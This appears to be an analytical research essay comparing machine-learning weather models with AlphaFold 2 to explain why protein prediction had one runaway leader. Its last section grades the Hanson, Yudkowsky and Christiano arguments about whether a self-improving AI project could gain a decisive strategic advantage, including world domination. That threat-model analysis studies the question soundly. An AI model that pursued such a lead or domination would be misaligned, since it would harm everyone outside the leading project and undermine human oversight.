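Energy companies are obvious customers for these models. A wind farm's output depends on the wind near the ground, so Pathak and colleagues chose surface wind as one of their two main targets. They mention planning energy storage and power transmission as uses. WeatherBench includes cloud cover partly because it matters for solar power.

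A forecast may be valuable to traders because they get it before others do. The US weather agency publishes each GFS forecast in stages, taking about 20 minutes to release three days' worth. Keisler's program picked up each stage as it came out, and his network extended it by another three days within about a second. On 25 January 2022, 22 minutes before the agency published its GFS forecast for ten days ahead, the network approximated how that forecast had changed since the previous run.

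Anyone trading gas or electricity on that forecast would have had 22 minutes to act before the rest of the market saw it. Keisler did not estimate what that lead was worth, and he left open whether his predictions were accurate enough to be useful. But he gave time-sensitive decisions as one reason for the experiment.

A first attempt cost a few thousand dollars, so a company could try the idea without a strong motive or a firm plan for making money from it.

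### Why 2022 and not 2020?

Radford and colleagues attribute the field's sudden growth to the release of ERA5, better machine-learning techniques and more computing power. The release of ERA5 can't explain the timing by itself. ECMWF's Peter Dueben and Peter Bauer had already used several years of ERA5 for their 2018 paper, and by February 2020 Rasp and colleagues had 40 years of it at full resolution. Low cost doesn't explain the timing either, since a 370-dollar experiment would have been affordable in 2020 too.

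The obstacle in 2020 was the size of the data. Stephan Rasp and colleagues wrote that high resolutions were still hard for neural networks because chip memory was limited and the data took time to load. The model that Rasp and Nils Thuerey published the following year took in roughly 200,000 numbers at a time. One of GraphCast's snapshots has 236 million, more than 1,000 times as many. During training, a chip also has to hold intermediate results from the network's layers.

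**New network designs.** Rasp and Thuerey used a convolutional network, a design long used for images. Pathak and colleagues calculated that running it at ERA5's full resolution would take at least 83 gigabytes of memory for a single example, compared with about 10 for FourCastNet. The real requirement would be higher, because the network would also need extra layers to carry information across the larger map.

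The designs that got around this problem were very recent. FourCastNet combined the vision transformer with the Fourier neural operator, and the team cites 2021 papers for both. Huawei started from the shifted-window transformer, which also dates from 2021. A graph-network paper from that year inspired Keisler, who was working on his model in the second half of the year. All of these designs came from outside meteorology, and anyone could read the papers.

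A team that wanted to work at full resolution needed a way to handle a very large map, and by the end of 2021 at least three were available.

The case is weaker for Keisler's own model, which ran on a coarser grid. He had only "mild empirical evidence" that graph networks were better than convolutional ones. He thought part of his success came from a simpler decision, to predict 78 values at each point when earlier models had predicted fewer than five. An older design that did the same at one-degree resolution might have worked fairly well in 2020. Nobody seems to have tried it, perhaps because few people expected it to work.

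Keisler lists his chip's larger memory among the reasons for his model's performance. His A100 had 40 gigabytes, while Rasp and Thuerey had used a graphics card with 11 and Jonathan Weyn's team had used a V100 with 16 or 32. He also lists a memory-saving technique that GraphCast's team used too.

Huawei trained Pangu-Weather on 192 V100s, the same type of chip that Weyn's team had used by 2020. Each chip held one training example at a time. Bi and colleagues say that limited memory kept them from using more variables or a deeper network. Newer chips therefore made the work cheaper and easier, but a company could manage without them if it paid for enough older ones.

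Early results from small training runs may have helped later teams get approval for larger ones. The first two papers of 2022 appeared a week apart, so neither team could have been encouraged by the other's success. Keisler's and Nvidia's training runs would each have cost less than $3,000 at Keisler's cloud rate. Before the end of the year, Huawei had used more than 100 times as much computing as Nvidia, and DeepMind about 30 times as much. A manager would find that kind of spending easier to approve after seeing what a small run could do. This is a guess, though, because none of the papers gives the date its budget was approved.

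The new designs explain the date better than the chips or the early results do. They reached several teams at the same time, and the first strong models followed within about a year. Better chips helped some teams more than others. Early results can explain why the field grew so quickly after February 2022, but not why it started then.

### Is it becoming more expensive to enter?

*Jigsaw* (Kieckhefen, Götz and colleagues, 2025) reports that computing needs have increased since FourCastNet, Pangu-Weather and GraphCast. Its most extreme example is ORBIT, which trained on 49,152 graphics processors and has up to 113 billion parameters, about 3,000 times as many as GraphCast.

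Larger networks seem to help. Kieckhefen and colleagues trained versions of their model with 250 million, 500 million and 1 billion parameters, and the larger ones had lower errors. They also expect the next generation of reanalysis to have a finer grid, which would make each snapshot too big for a single processor in training. Developers would then have to divide both the network and the weather map among several processors, as Kieckhefen's team at a German research university did. ECMWF already splits AIFS across several processors, but not the map. This kind of splitting takes specialised engineering as well as money, and Keisler probably could not have done it alone in six months.

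But a good forecast does not yet require a huge training run. Despite its size, ORBIT uses a 1.4-degree grid, much coarser than GraphCast's. *ArchesWeatherGen*, published in April 2026 by five researchers at public institutions, describes an ensemble model that beat ECMWF's physics-based ensemble on all of WeatherBench 2's main variables. Training the model took 45 V100-days, which would cost about 1,500 dollars at Keisler's rate.

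The saving came partly from its coarse grid of 1.5 degrees, about 167 km at the equator, and partly from the method. The team first trained ordinary networks to predict the average outcome, then trained a generative network only on the differences between those predictions and the actual weather. A model this coarse can't show a local storm or the wind in a particular valley, but a small academic group can still compete at forecasting large-scale weather. A weather service can avoid most of the training by adapting a model someone else released, as the US agency did with GraphCast.

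At higher resolutions, teams may lack data rather than chips. Pathak and colleagues estimated in 2022 that they could train FourCastNet on 40 years of global weather at 5 km resolution in about two months with the hardware then available, but no such dataset existed.

The newest systems also use some private data that a rival can't copy from a published paper, such as WindBorne's balloon readings and Google's own rainfall dataset. So far, such datasets are the exception. A new entrant could collect most of the station readings and storm records that Google used, but would need more time and more knowledge of weather instruments than Keisler needed.

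## Why did protein structure prediction produce a single leader?

DeepMind led protein structure prediction in 2020 probably because it had combined several new ideas into a method that no rival was close to finding. Weather teams could adapt published designs, and two of them published accurate models within weeks of each other. Free data and affordable computing can't explain the difference, because both fields had them. No weather model has been as far ahead of its rivals in accuracy as AlphaFold 2 was, but a university laboratory came close to matching it in under eight months.

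### The task and the contest

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape. Biologists know the amino acid sequences of billions of proteins, but working out a single shape in the laboratory takes months to years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports that the shapes of around 100,000 distinct proteins were known. A prediction program takes a sequence and estimates where the protein's atoms will be.

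CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction) tests such programs every two years. *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021) describes the 14th round, CASP14, held in 2020. The organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have just worked out, or soon will, but have not made public. They send out the sequences, and teams usually have three weeks to return predictions. Independent assessors then compare these with the laboratory results. Ninety-seven groups from 19 countries took part in CASP14.

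CASP is a stricter test than WeatherBench 2 because entrants make their predictions while the answers are still secret. WeatherBench 2 uses past weather that anyone can download, so a developer could favour a design because it does well on the test year, even without meaning to.

The main score is the GDT (global distance test). The assessors overlay the predicted shape on the real one and count the amino acids that land close to their true positions. They use four limits, of 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms (a carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide), and average the results:

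$$\text{GDT} = \frac{P_1+P_2+P_4+P_8}{4}$$

Here $P_d$ is the largest percentage of amino acids that an overlay can bring within $d$ ångströms of their positions in the laboratory structure. If a prediction gets 50 per cent within 1 ångström, 80 per cent within 2, 95 per cent within 4 and all of them within 8, its GDT is 325/4, or about 81. A prediction that scores above 50 usually has the right overall fold. Laboratory structures contain errors, so the organisers expected even excellent predictions to score no higher than about 90.

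### How far ahead was AlphaFold 2?

*Applying and improving AlphaFold at CASP14* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) reports a median GDT of 92.4 for AlphaFold 2. That is DeepMind's own figure, but it fits the organisers' finding that about two-thirds of the targets had a prediction above 90. Another group did better than AlphaFold 2 on only four of the 96 targets.

| Measure | AlphaFold 2 | Best rival |
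|---|---|---|
| Average GDT on difficult targets | 84.6 | 66.5 |
| Median error in the position of the protein's backbone | 0.96 ångströms | 2.8 ångströms |
| Summed z-score | 244.0 | 90.8 |

The GDT figures come from *Topology evaluation of models for difficult targets in the 14th round* (2021), by Kinch, Pei and colleagues, who assessed the difficult targets. The 66.5 overstates how well any single rival did, since it takes the best prediction from any other group for each target. On about 40 per cent of these targets, some rival came within 15 per cent of AlphaFold 2's score. On others the gap was much larger. For one coronavirus protein, AlphaFold 2 scored 87.0 and the next best group 42.9. Three of the five assessors later co-wrote a paper with the runner-up, David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, so they had no obvious reason to favour DeepMind.

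A z-score is the number of standard deviations by which a prediction beats the average prediction for the same target. CASP's *TS Analysis* adds up z-scores over 92 protein domains (parts of proteins that the assessors score separately). AlphaFold 2 averaged 2.65 per domain, and the runner-up, Baker's group, averaged 0.99. Baker's group totalled 90.8 or 92.1, depending on how heavily the formula penalises bad predictions.

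Position errors are a better guide to relative accuracy than the ratio of 2.7 between the z-score totals, because z-scores also depend on how much the groups' scores vary. If all the other groups had scored about the same, even a modest lead would have produced a large z-score. AlphaFold 2's position error was 66 per cent smaller than its nearest rival's, while GraphCast's error in five-day forecasts was about 7 per cent smaller than Pangu-Weather's.

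Percentages of two different kinds of error are only roughly comparable, but the expected limit of 90 gives another way to judge the margin. On the difficult targets, the other groups together were 23.5 points short of that limit. AlphaFold 2 scored 18.1 points higher than they did, closing about 77 per cent of that gap.

AlphaFold 2's lead was smaller where biologists already knew the shape of a similar protein. *Protein Structure Prediction*, a review of the field, compares the leading entrants by TM-score, another measure of similarity, on which a perfect prediction scores 1. The table shows the review's figures for AlphaFold 2 and Baker's group.

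| Known proteins with a similar shape | Targets | AlphaFold 2 | Baker's group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close match | 22 | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.11 |
| Harder match | 28 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Remote match only | 14 | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.18 |
| No detectable match | 23 | 0.84 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

Lupas, Pereira and Hartmann (2020), in *High Accuracy Assessment in CASP14*, found the same pattern with other scores. CASP also picks hard targets. According to *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, most are harder to predict than a newly solved structure chosen at random. AlphaFold 2's lead was therefore probably smaller on ordinary proteins than in the contest, though still large.

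Manual work can't account for DeepMind's lead across the whole contest, because almost all of its predictions came straight from the automatic system. Its staff intervened manually for only a few targets. For nine parts of one very large protein, this raised the average GDT from 67.4 to 85.4, but an improved version of the system later scored 86.5 on the same parts without manual help.

### How many months did rivals need?

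The CASP14 results came out on about 30 November 2020. DeepMind outlined its method at the conference but did not publish it. Baker's laboratory began testing combinations of the outlined ideas, and by 15 May 2021 it had its own program, RoseTTAFold, running in a continuous blind test called CAMEO. The RoseTTAFold paper, *Accurate prediction of protein structures and interactions using a 3-track neural network* (Baek, DiMaio and colleagues, 2021), came out on 15 July 2021, the same day that DeepMind published AlphaFold 2 in full.

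RoseTTAFold clearly beat every CASP14 method that Baek and colleagues compared it with except DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. They describe RoseTTAFold's accuracy as "approaching" that of AlphaFold 2. It also ranked first among the servers in CAMEO, which did not include AlphaFold 2.

OpenFold, an open-source copy of AlphaFold 2, matched its accuracy. *OpenProteinSet*, a paper of August 2023, reports an average GDT of 73.8 for OpenFold and 74.6 for AlphaFold 2 on 90 protein domains from the next CASP. The difference is well within the margin of error, and OpenFold did at least as well on exactly half of the domains. OpenFold's developers had released the program before that paper, so it matched AlphaFold 2 by August 2023 at the latest. They had more recent training data than AlphaFold 2's developers and used AlphaFold 2 to generate some of it.

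| Leader | Rival | How close the rival came | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | RoseTTAFold | close, but still behind | 7.5 |
| AlphaFold 2 | OpenFold | level | at most 33 |
| GraphCast | FuXi | within 2 per cent | 6 |
| GraphCast | Aurora | lower error | 17 |
| GenCast | AIFS-CRPS or FourCastNet 3 | about level | 12 to 19 |

The two fields look fairly similar in this table. RoseTTAFold took only slightly longer to come close to AlphaFold 2 than FuXi did to match GraphCast. OpenFold may have taken longer than any weather rival, but its developers had less reason to hurry. Anyone could run AlphaFold 2 from July 2021, so a copy was useful mainly to people who wanted to retrain the model.

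Counting from the announcement also understates DeepMind's lead. The contest ran from May to July 2020, so DeepMind had a working system at least four months before rivals saw the results.

The gaps in months are also not directly comparable, because the Pangu-Weather and GraphCast teams worked independently, while Baker's laboratory built RoseTTAFold after hearing what DeepMind had done. The best GDT scores on difficult targets averaged 62 in 2018 and, leaving out AlphaFold 2, 66.5 in 2020. At that pace, teams without knowledge of DeepMind's approach would have taken about eight years to close the remaining 18-point gap to AlphaFold 2. That estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the targets changed between contests and the 2018 figure includes the first AlphaFold's predictions. But it suggests that no other team was within a few months of the same result.

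### Possible causes in both fields

A feature that both fields shared to a similar degree can't by itself explain why only one had a single leader. The table therefore compares the two fields on the likely causes.

| Possible cause | Proteins in 2020 | Weather in 2022 | Could it explain the difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public training data | Protein Data Bank | ERA5 | No |
| Public test | CASP | WeatherBench | No |
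| Affordable computing | 128 processor cores for about 11 days | from 1 chip for 5.5 days to 192 chips for about 60 | Probably not |
| Well-funded entrants | DeepMind and at least one other technology company | Nvidia, Huawei and DeepMind | Partly |
| Difficulty of the recipe | several new components combined | existing designs adapted | Yes |
| Amount of training data | about 100,000 distinct structures | about 57,000 six-hour steps, each covering the whole globe | Yes, by making design matter more |
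| Disclosure of methods | outline with the results, full paper 7.5 months later | full paper with the results | Only how long the lead lasted |
| Existing baseline | poor on difficult proteins | already strong | Partly |
| A shared ceiling | far above the rivals' scores | limits from chaos and the starting state | Partly |

**Public data.** DeepMind trained AlphaFold 2 on structures from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive. It also searched public collections of protein sequences, including BFD, which was custom-made for the purpose but was also used by several other CASP teams. Jumper and colleagues found that the average GDT fell by 0.4 without BFD, by 0.7 without MGnify, another large collection, and by 6.1 without both. The largest drop is a third of the 18-point gap on difficult targets, so worse sequence data could explain only part of a rival's deficit.

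CASP is a public test that compares all teams at one moment, while weather teams publish when they are ready. A fixed deadline can make one team look alone when another is almost finished. But a weather forecasting contest at the end of November 2022 would have produced two leaders about 7 per cent apart, because Huawei had Pangu-Weather by then and DeepMind had finished GraphCast or nearly finished it.

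One training run of AlphaFold 2 took about a week, plus four days of fine-tuning, on 128 cores of Google's TPU v3 chips. GraphCast, which was trained on newer chips, probably needed at least as much computing as one such run. DeepMind trained an initial AlphaFold 2 network and then five final ones, so the total may have been several times larger. That total was a lot for a university but not for a large company.

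Computing may still explain part of the gap that remained between RoseTTAFold and AlphaFold 2. Baek and colleagues list limited memory, which restricted the size of their networks, among the possible reasons for AlphaFold 2's advantage. Another possible reason they give is that DeepMind used more computing for each prediction, in some cases several processors for days. This second explanation now looks less likely, because DeepMind later found that AlphaFold 2 was as accurate, or almost as accurate, without the repeated runs that had made it eight times slower.

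### A recipe that was hard to find

Before AlphaFold 2, most programs based on neural networks worked in two stages. A network predicted the distances between pairs of amino acids, and a separate hand-designed procedure then searched for a shape that fitted those distances. A few teams had trained networks to produce the shape directly, but Jumper and colleagues note that these networks were less accurate than the two-stage programs.

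AlphaFold 2 also produces the shape directly, using several components that DeepMind developed for the purpose. Its input includes the sequences of related proteins, because amino acids that touch tend to change together during evolution. The network keeps one table for these sequences and another for pairs of amino acids. In each of 48 blocks, it uses each table to update the other.

The network updates the pair table using triangles of amino acids. If amino acid A is close to B, and B is close to C, then A can't be far from C, so the network uses two sides of each triangle to correct the third. This helps make the distances in the table possible for a real object.

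The next part of the network turns the tables into a three-dimensional shape. It treats each amino acid as a separate body with its own position and orientation, all starting at the same point. It moves them without enforcing the links of the chain, so every part of the protein can shift at once. The result then goes back through the whole network for further correction.

DeepMind also used the network to enlarge its training set. An early version predicted structures for about 350,000 sequences with no measured structure. The team kept the high-confidence predictions and trained a new network on a mixture of these and measured structures.

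Jumper and colleagues removed components of AlphaFold 2 one at a time and found that many contributed to its accuracy. But the network still made highly accurate predictions with either of its two kinds of triangle update alone, and it could also reach high accuracy without the extra training set. Its advantage seems to have come from many gains that added up, so a rival with only one of the ideas would have got only part of the benefit.

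RoseTTAFold supports this. Baek and colleagues list five advances that DeepMind had outlined at the conference:

- feeding the related sequences to the network directly, without first reducing them to statistics;
- using attention, which can connect amino acids that are far apart in the chain;
- passing information back and forth between the sequences and the map of distances;
- adjusting the positions of atoms in three dimensions with a network that handles rotations correctly;
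- training everything together, from the sequence to the final shape.

Baker's team had no published method to follow, so it tried many ways of combining sequences, distances and three-dimensional positions. A network that linked the sequences to the distance map performed considerably better than the laboratory's earlier program, and adding three-dimensional positions improved it again. Unlike this final design, AlphaFold 2 works out the three-dimensional shape only after processing the sequences and distances.

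So a team that knew the outline could build something nearly as good within months, with far less computing power. The hard part was finding the combination, and in 2020 only DeepMind had done that.

The field's history is evidence that the recipe was difficult, and it avoids the circular argument that the recipe must have been difficult because only one team found it. Researchers had worked on protein structure prediction for more than 50 years, and teams had tested their methods in 13 earlier rounds of CASP. In weather forecasting, by contrast, Ryan Keisler built a competitive model alone in about six months, and the companies also started from published designs.

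### Scarce data made the design matter more

Protein researchers had much less training data than weather researchers. The Protein Data Bank held about 100,000 distinct structures, while ERA5 covers the whole atmosphere hour by hour for several decades.

A network with a fairly general design can find the regularities in the weather because there is so much data. When data is scarce, it helps to build in knowledge, such as the fact that distances must obey the triangle inequality. Jumper and colleagues credit their success partly to this, writing that building in geometry and physics produced a network that "learns far more efficiently from the limited data" in the archive.

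This may explain why architecture mattered so much for proteins but, judging by tests on the weather model Mosaic, so little for weather. The amount of data is hard to compare between the fields, though, because successive weather maps are very similar, so 40 years of them contain far fewer independent examples than maps.

### The existing baseline

ECMWF's physics-based model, the IFS, was already good, and it had produced the training data, ERA5. A network that imitated ERA5 well would be about as accurate as the IFS, whoever had designed it. Protein researchers had no comparable model to produce training data, because simulating the physics of folding was too demanding even for moderate-sized proteins. Their training examples had to come from laboratories.

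A strong baseline also limits how impressive a new model can look. GraphCast's five-day error was 10 per cent lower than HRES's, and any other model that beat HRES would have been within 10 per cent of GraphCast. For difficult proteins, the best earlier methods left far more room for one team to outperform the others.

The results for different types of protein give some support to this. AlphaFold 2 led Baker's group by 0.11 on the TM-score when a similar protein was available to copy from, and by 0.23 when there was none. But a good baseline didn't reduce the lead when measured by how far each fell short of a perfect score. On the easiest targets, AlphaFold 2 fell short by 0.05 and Baker's group by 0.16, so AlphaFold 2's shortfall was 69 per cent smaller. On the hardest targets, it was 59 per cent smaller.

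A strong baseline doesn't rule out a wide gap between models. Pangu-Weather, for example, was far more accurate than FourCastNet, but its lead lasted only until GraphCast appeared seven weeks later. Unlike protein prediction, weather forecasting had another team that was about to finish. The baseline can't be the whole explanation, though it may have helped by making the problem easier to solve.

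Only one protein team reached a GDT of 90. If several had, they would have looked equal because the laboratory data could not separate scores that high.

### Money, and DeepMind's earlier lead

Few of the groups at CASP14 had the resources of a large technology company. Besides DeepMind, the Chinese technology company Baidu entered a team, BaiduUSA, which finished well down the table. Having a large company behind a team was therefore not enough to secure a high ranking, although Baidu's result does not indicate how much it spent on the project.

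DeepMind also won CASP in 2018, the first time it entered, with a different system, the original AlphaFold. *Before and after AlphaFold2* gives that system a summed z-score of 68.3 on difficult targets, compared with 48.2 for the next group, a ratio of 1.4. In 2020 the ratio on a similar set of targets was about 2.5.

DeepMind had plenty of money in both years, and both contests relied on the same public archive. The largest known change was in the method, since Jumper and colleagues describe the 2020 system as "entirely different" from the earlier one. This is good evidence that the new method caused most of the increase. But DeepMind could also have enlarged its team or computing budget, and it needed money and staff to develop the new method.

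The first AlphaFold's lead did not last. Pereira, Simpkin and colleagues (2021) report in *High-accuracy protein structure prediction in CASP14* that the second-best method of 2020 was better than the best of 2018. Kryshtafovych and colleagues add that other groups had by then put methods of about that quality into automatic servers, some of them public. Without AlphaFold 2, protein prediction between 2018 and 2020 would have developed much more like the weather models, with one team slightly ahead and the others catching up within two years.

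Secrecy probably extended DeepMind's lead after its 2020 win, but it can't explain the win itself, because no entrant had to reveal its current method before the contest. Protein researchers then had to work from DeepMind's outline for more than seven months, whereas weather teams published their methods and results together, so rivals could start work the same day. Even after July 2021, DeepMind had not released the code and data needed to train the network, according to *AlphaFold predictions of fold-switched conformations are driven by structure memorization*, so OpenFold's developers had to recreate both.

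### Did AlphaFold bring companies into weather forecasting?

AlphaFold 2, the single leader in protein structure prediction, may have helped draw several developers into weather forecasting. Its success came 15 months before the first strong weather models and showed technology companies that a neural network could transform an old scientific problem and earn a great deal of attention. That may have persuaded Nvidia or Huawei to try forecasting the weather.

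AlphaFold 2 also upset the assumption that methods based on data would never reach atomic accuracy without help from physics. CASP had run a separate category for refining predictions since 2008 because of that assumption. Kryshtafovych and colleagues conclude from the 2020 results that the assumption was apparently wrong. Many weather scientists held a similar assumption about forecasting, and ECMWF was doubtful about weather networks at around that time. An executive who had seen experts be wrong about proteins might have been more willing to bet against the experts on weather.

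The weather teams' papers point to other influences, mainly earlier networks and the practical value of faster forecasts. Some of the researchers, such as Jaideep Pathak of the FourCastNet team, were working on machine-learning weather models by 2020.

Companies don't normally explain their budgets in scientific papers, so these statements don't rule out that AlphaFold had an influence. It is plausible that AlphaFold 2 made managers more willing to fund such projects, but less likely that it gave the researchers the idea.

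### Evidence that could separate the causes

Comparing proteins with weather can't isolate the cause, because the two fields differ in the difficulty of the method, the amount of data, the baseline and the number of well-funded entrants, and any of these differences could explain the outcome. Comparing 2018 with 2020 is more informative because fewer things changed, and it suggests that the method was the main cause. It doesn't show why no other team had found the method.

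To test the role of data, a researcher could train GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and a simpler network on one year of ERA5 instead of 40, using the same amount of computing for each. If the gaps in accuracy between them grew much wider, scarce data would be a good explanation for why design mattered more in proteins. Training RoseTTAFold on DeepMind's hardware would show how much of its remaining gap with AlphaFold2 came from memory limits.

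Company records of when Nvidia, Huawei and DeepMind approved their weather projects, and the reasons they gave at the time, could show whether AlphaFold 2 influenced their decisions to enter the field. Records of failed attempts would be just as useful, because a field can look easy when only the successes are public.

Evidence from more fields would help most, especially problems with a strong physics-based baseline and a difficult recipe, or with a weak baseline but a solution within reach of published designs. These would show whether the baseline or the recipe matters more. Researchers would need to choose the fields before looking at who led them, because otherwise they could easily pick ones that fit the explanation.

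## What does the case show about whether one AI project could gain a decisive lead?

The weather models are modest evidence that a well-funded AI developer will have close rivals, but almost no evidence about an AI that can improve itself. Researchers were arguing long before 2022 about whether one AI project could pull far ahead of all the others. AlphaFold 2, unlike the weather models, seems to support the view that one could.

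In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a "decisive strategic advantage" as technological and other advantages great enough to achieve complete world domination. *Decisive strategic advantage*, a 2023 wiki entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the circumstances. A technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

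No weather model comes close to providing a decisive lead. Forecasts 12 hours better than its neighbours' would help a country plan but wouldn't give it power over them. The weather case can therefore help with only part of the question, which is whether one project can get far ahead at all.

### Yudkowsky's case for a runaway leader

In 2008, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) debated whether one AI project could gain a decisive lead. MIRI later published the debate as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for an AI that improves itself extremely fast.

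Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, recalls that most of his argument was about self-improvement. He argued that an AI good at designing AI could build a better version of itself, which could then build an even better one. He also argued that basic design can matter more than accumulated knowledge, citing the gap between humans and chimpanzees.

The 2017 essay adds evidence that doesn't depend on self-improvement. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go entirely by playing against itself, without drawing on centuries of expert knowledge, and was better than any human after three days. Yudkowsky argued that if Hanson were right, one laboratory shouldn't have been able to do this, because adapting AI to a new field would require components from many companies. He wrote that if nobody else could build AlphaGo Zero, the reason was Google's own chips, DeepMind's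 expertise, or both.

MIRI (2021) published a discussion between Yudkowsky and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano about Christiano's essay *Takeoff Speeds*. In it, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) disagree about how often one team gets far ahead. Yudkowsky's examples of such a lead include AlphaFold 2, which he says combined ideas from around the field in a way that only DeepMind knew how to.

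He also argues that heavy spending on a field doesn't ensure two teams will try the same thing. Many companies were investing in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team of comparable size and backing was building anything like it. In his view, important advances often come from areas where investment is too thin "to guarantee overlap". He accepts that some competitive industries progress through many tiny innovations, but sees no reason to assume powerful AI will come from one of them.

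### Hanson's and Christiano's case for close rivals

Hanson agrees that a firm can get ahead with one product. In a blog post after AlphaGo's success, he wrote that a small team can often innovate in secret, and that a single innovation sometimes makes a big difference to a product's value. But he thinks such large gains are rare, that most value comes from many small improvements, and that most innovation comes from detailed practice instead of targeted research. According to Yudkowsky, Hanson also expected AI companies to rely on accumulated knowledge of each field and on components from specialised suppliers.

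In a conversation with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, another researcher who forecasts AI progress, Christiano says that big jumps occur mainly where few people work, and become much rarer as a technology grows into an industry. In a later conversation, the three return to the reason, which is that it takes more to do much better in an area that many people have already searched. Christiano also expects someone to build a slightly worse version of any powerful system first, because that version would already be worth a lot of money.

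Go was a big jump by Christiano's own estimate. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results. DeepMind's best system was about 3,200 points above the leading program of five years earlier, so it was ahead of the trend by

$$\frac{3{,}200}{200} - 5 = 11 \text{ years}$$

Faster hardware explains at least two of those years, and the rating method probably exaggerates the gain. Christiano's best guess was still about ten years. He attributes the jump to how little anyone had invested in Go before, and says such jumps happen when a large laboratory takes over a problem from individual programmers.

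### Grading the two sides on weather

Neither the 2017 essay nor the 2021 conversations predict anything about weather forecasting, so anyone grading them has to work out in hindsight what they would have predicted. Yudkowsky warned about this use of hindsight, saying that people can always find a trend line that ends where reality did. He also declined most of Christiano's offers to bet on the near future, because he didn't claim to know much about the period before very powerful AI.

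The table gives predictions that a reader could reasonably have drawn from each argument at the end of 2021.

| View | Prediction for weather models | Outcome | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | One laboratory, probably DeepMind, would be far ahead | Huawei published 51 days before DeepMind; DeepMind later led in ensembles for 12 to 19 months | Mostly wrong |
| Yudkowsky | Networks would overtake the experts' systems quickly and without their knowledge | Networks overtook HRES within two years of being far behind, but learned from ERA5 | Half right |
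| Hanson | Teams would rely on data and components from many others | They used ERA5, WeatherBench and published network designs | Right |
| Hanson | Most progress would come from practitioners' small improvements | Technology companies made the largest gains, with few meteorologists | Mostly wrong |
| Christiano | Slightly worse models would come before the best ones | Keisler's model and FourCastNet came before Pangu-Weather and GraphCast | Right |
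| Christiano | Gains would shrink as more teams joined | The best five-day score improved greatly in 2022 and by about 1 per cent in the next three years | Mostly right |

Yudkowsky argues that a single team often gets far ahead, which allows for fields where none does. The arrival of weather models from several developers at once counts against him only if he expected such leads to be the normal result.

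His second prediction fails in an important way. AlphaGo Zero produced its own training data by playing itself, but a weather network can't generate real weather to learn from. It has to learn from the meteorologists' work in ERA5, so the accumulated knowledge Hanson emphasized was still essential, even though the new teams didn't need to have it themselves.

Christiano's rule fits this case, but what it predicts depends on what counts as the field. Only a few researchers were working on machine-learning weather models in 2021, so the rule allows a big jump once large companies arrive. Weather forecasting as a whole was crowded and valuable, so the rule predicts small steps there. The results fit both predictions, because the new models were far better than earlier networks but only about 10 per cent better than HRES. The case is therefore not a hard test of the rule, which can accommodate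 either outcome.

Protein structure prediction raises the same difficulty. The 2020 contest had many entrants, but few had a large company's budget. Christiano said in 2021 that he didn't know how many people worked on the problem, and guessed that AlphaFold 2 was worth little. If he was right about its value, AlphaFold 2 doesn't contradict his rule, but a critic could fairly ask how anyone would identify a crowded, valuable field in advance.

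Yudkowsky made one general prediction that covers weather. He expected the time between an AI's first success at a narrow task and its overtaking the best humans to keep getting shorter. The rapid progress of weather networks fits this if HRES stands in for the best humans. But Christiano also expected such transitions to take years instead of decades, so this progress doesn't favour either of them.

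### Why the case seems to favour Hanson and Christiano

The strongest evidence for their side comes from comparing DeepMind's results in two fields. In 2020, DeepMind had no close rival in protein structure prediction. Two years later it had the same parent company, access to Google's chips and some of the world's best machine-learning researchers, yet Huawei produced a similar weather forecast first. DeepMind's skill at combining ideas therefore can't have been enough. A large lead also required a field where rivals couldn't easily find another route.

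Using a narrow result like this against Yudkowsky is also fair, because he uses such results himself. In November 2021, he and Christiano discussed EfficientZero, a program that reportedly learned Atari games from only 100,000 frames. Yudkowsky suggested that the result, if true, contradicted Christiano's view of modern AI.

However, Google's later record supports Hanson and Christiano less well. DeepMind's first ensemble model had no clear equal for at least a year, and Google probably leads in daily forecasting now. A lead of that size is still far too small to be decisive.

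### Can a lead compound?

Yudkowsky's main argument was about self-improvement, and a weather model can't improve itself. A more accurate forecast doesn't help anyone design a better neural network. Google reused parts of its earlier models, but people still did the research.

This matters even if progress is as gradual as Christiano expects. He suggested that AI output might double once a year until AI takes over improving AI, after which the next doublings might take six months and then three. Suppose the doubling time keeps halving, and a rival follows the same path six months behind the leader. The table starts at the beginning of the last one-year doubling.

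| Month | Leader's doublings | Rival's doublings | Leader's output compared with rival's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 2 | 1 | 2.0 times |
| 21 | 3 | 1.5 | 2.8 times |
| 22.5 | 4 | 1.75 | 4.8 times |

The last column is 2 raised to the difference between the two numbers of doublings. The rival is always six months behind, but those six months contain more and more doublings. In weather forecasting, a six-month delay put Fudan University at almost no disadvantage, because other models had barely improved on GraphCast's accuracy by the time FuXi appeared.

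The example shows why short gaps between weather models don't guarantee small gaps in capability between self-improving AIs, which is the most serious objection to generalising from weather. But it assumes that the rival can't copy the leader, whereas weather teams copied each other constantly, and it doesn't show that an output 4.8 times as large would be decisive.

### Does it matter that the task is narrow?

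A weather model does one job, and chaos in the atmosphere limits how accurate its forecasts can be, so one could argue that no developer had room to get far ahead.

Weather forecasting is a narrow task and its score has a ceiling, which may have reduced the gaps between models but can't fully explain why those gaps were small. Protein structure prediction is also narrow and its score also has a ceiling, yet AlphaFold 2 had a very large lead. GraphCast's successors also showed that weather models still had room to improve.

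Yudkowsky admitted that AlphaGo wasn't a general AI, but still counted it as evidence about how fast capabilities can grow and how much one laboratory can do alone. By the same standard, he can't easily dismiss weather models for being narrow.

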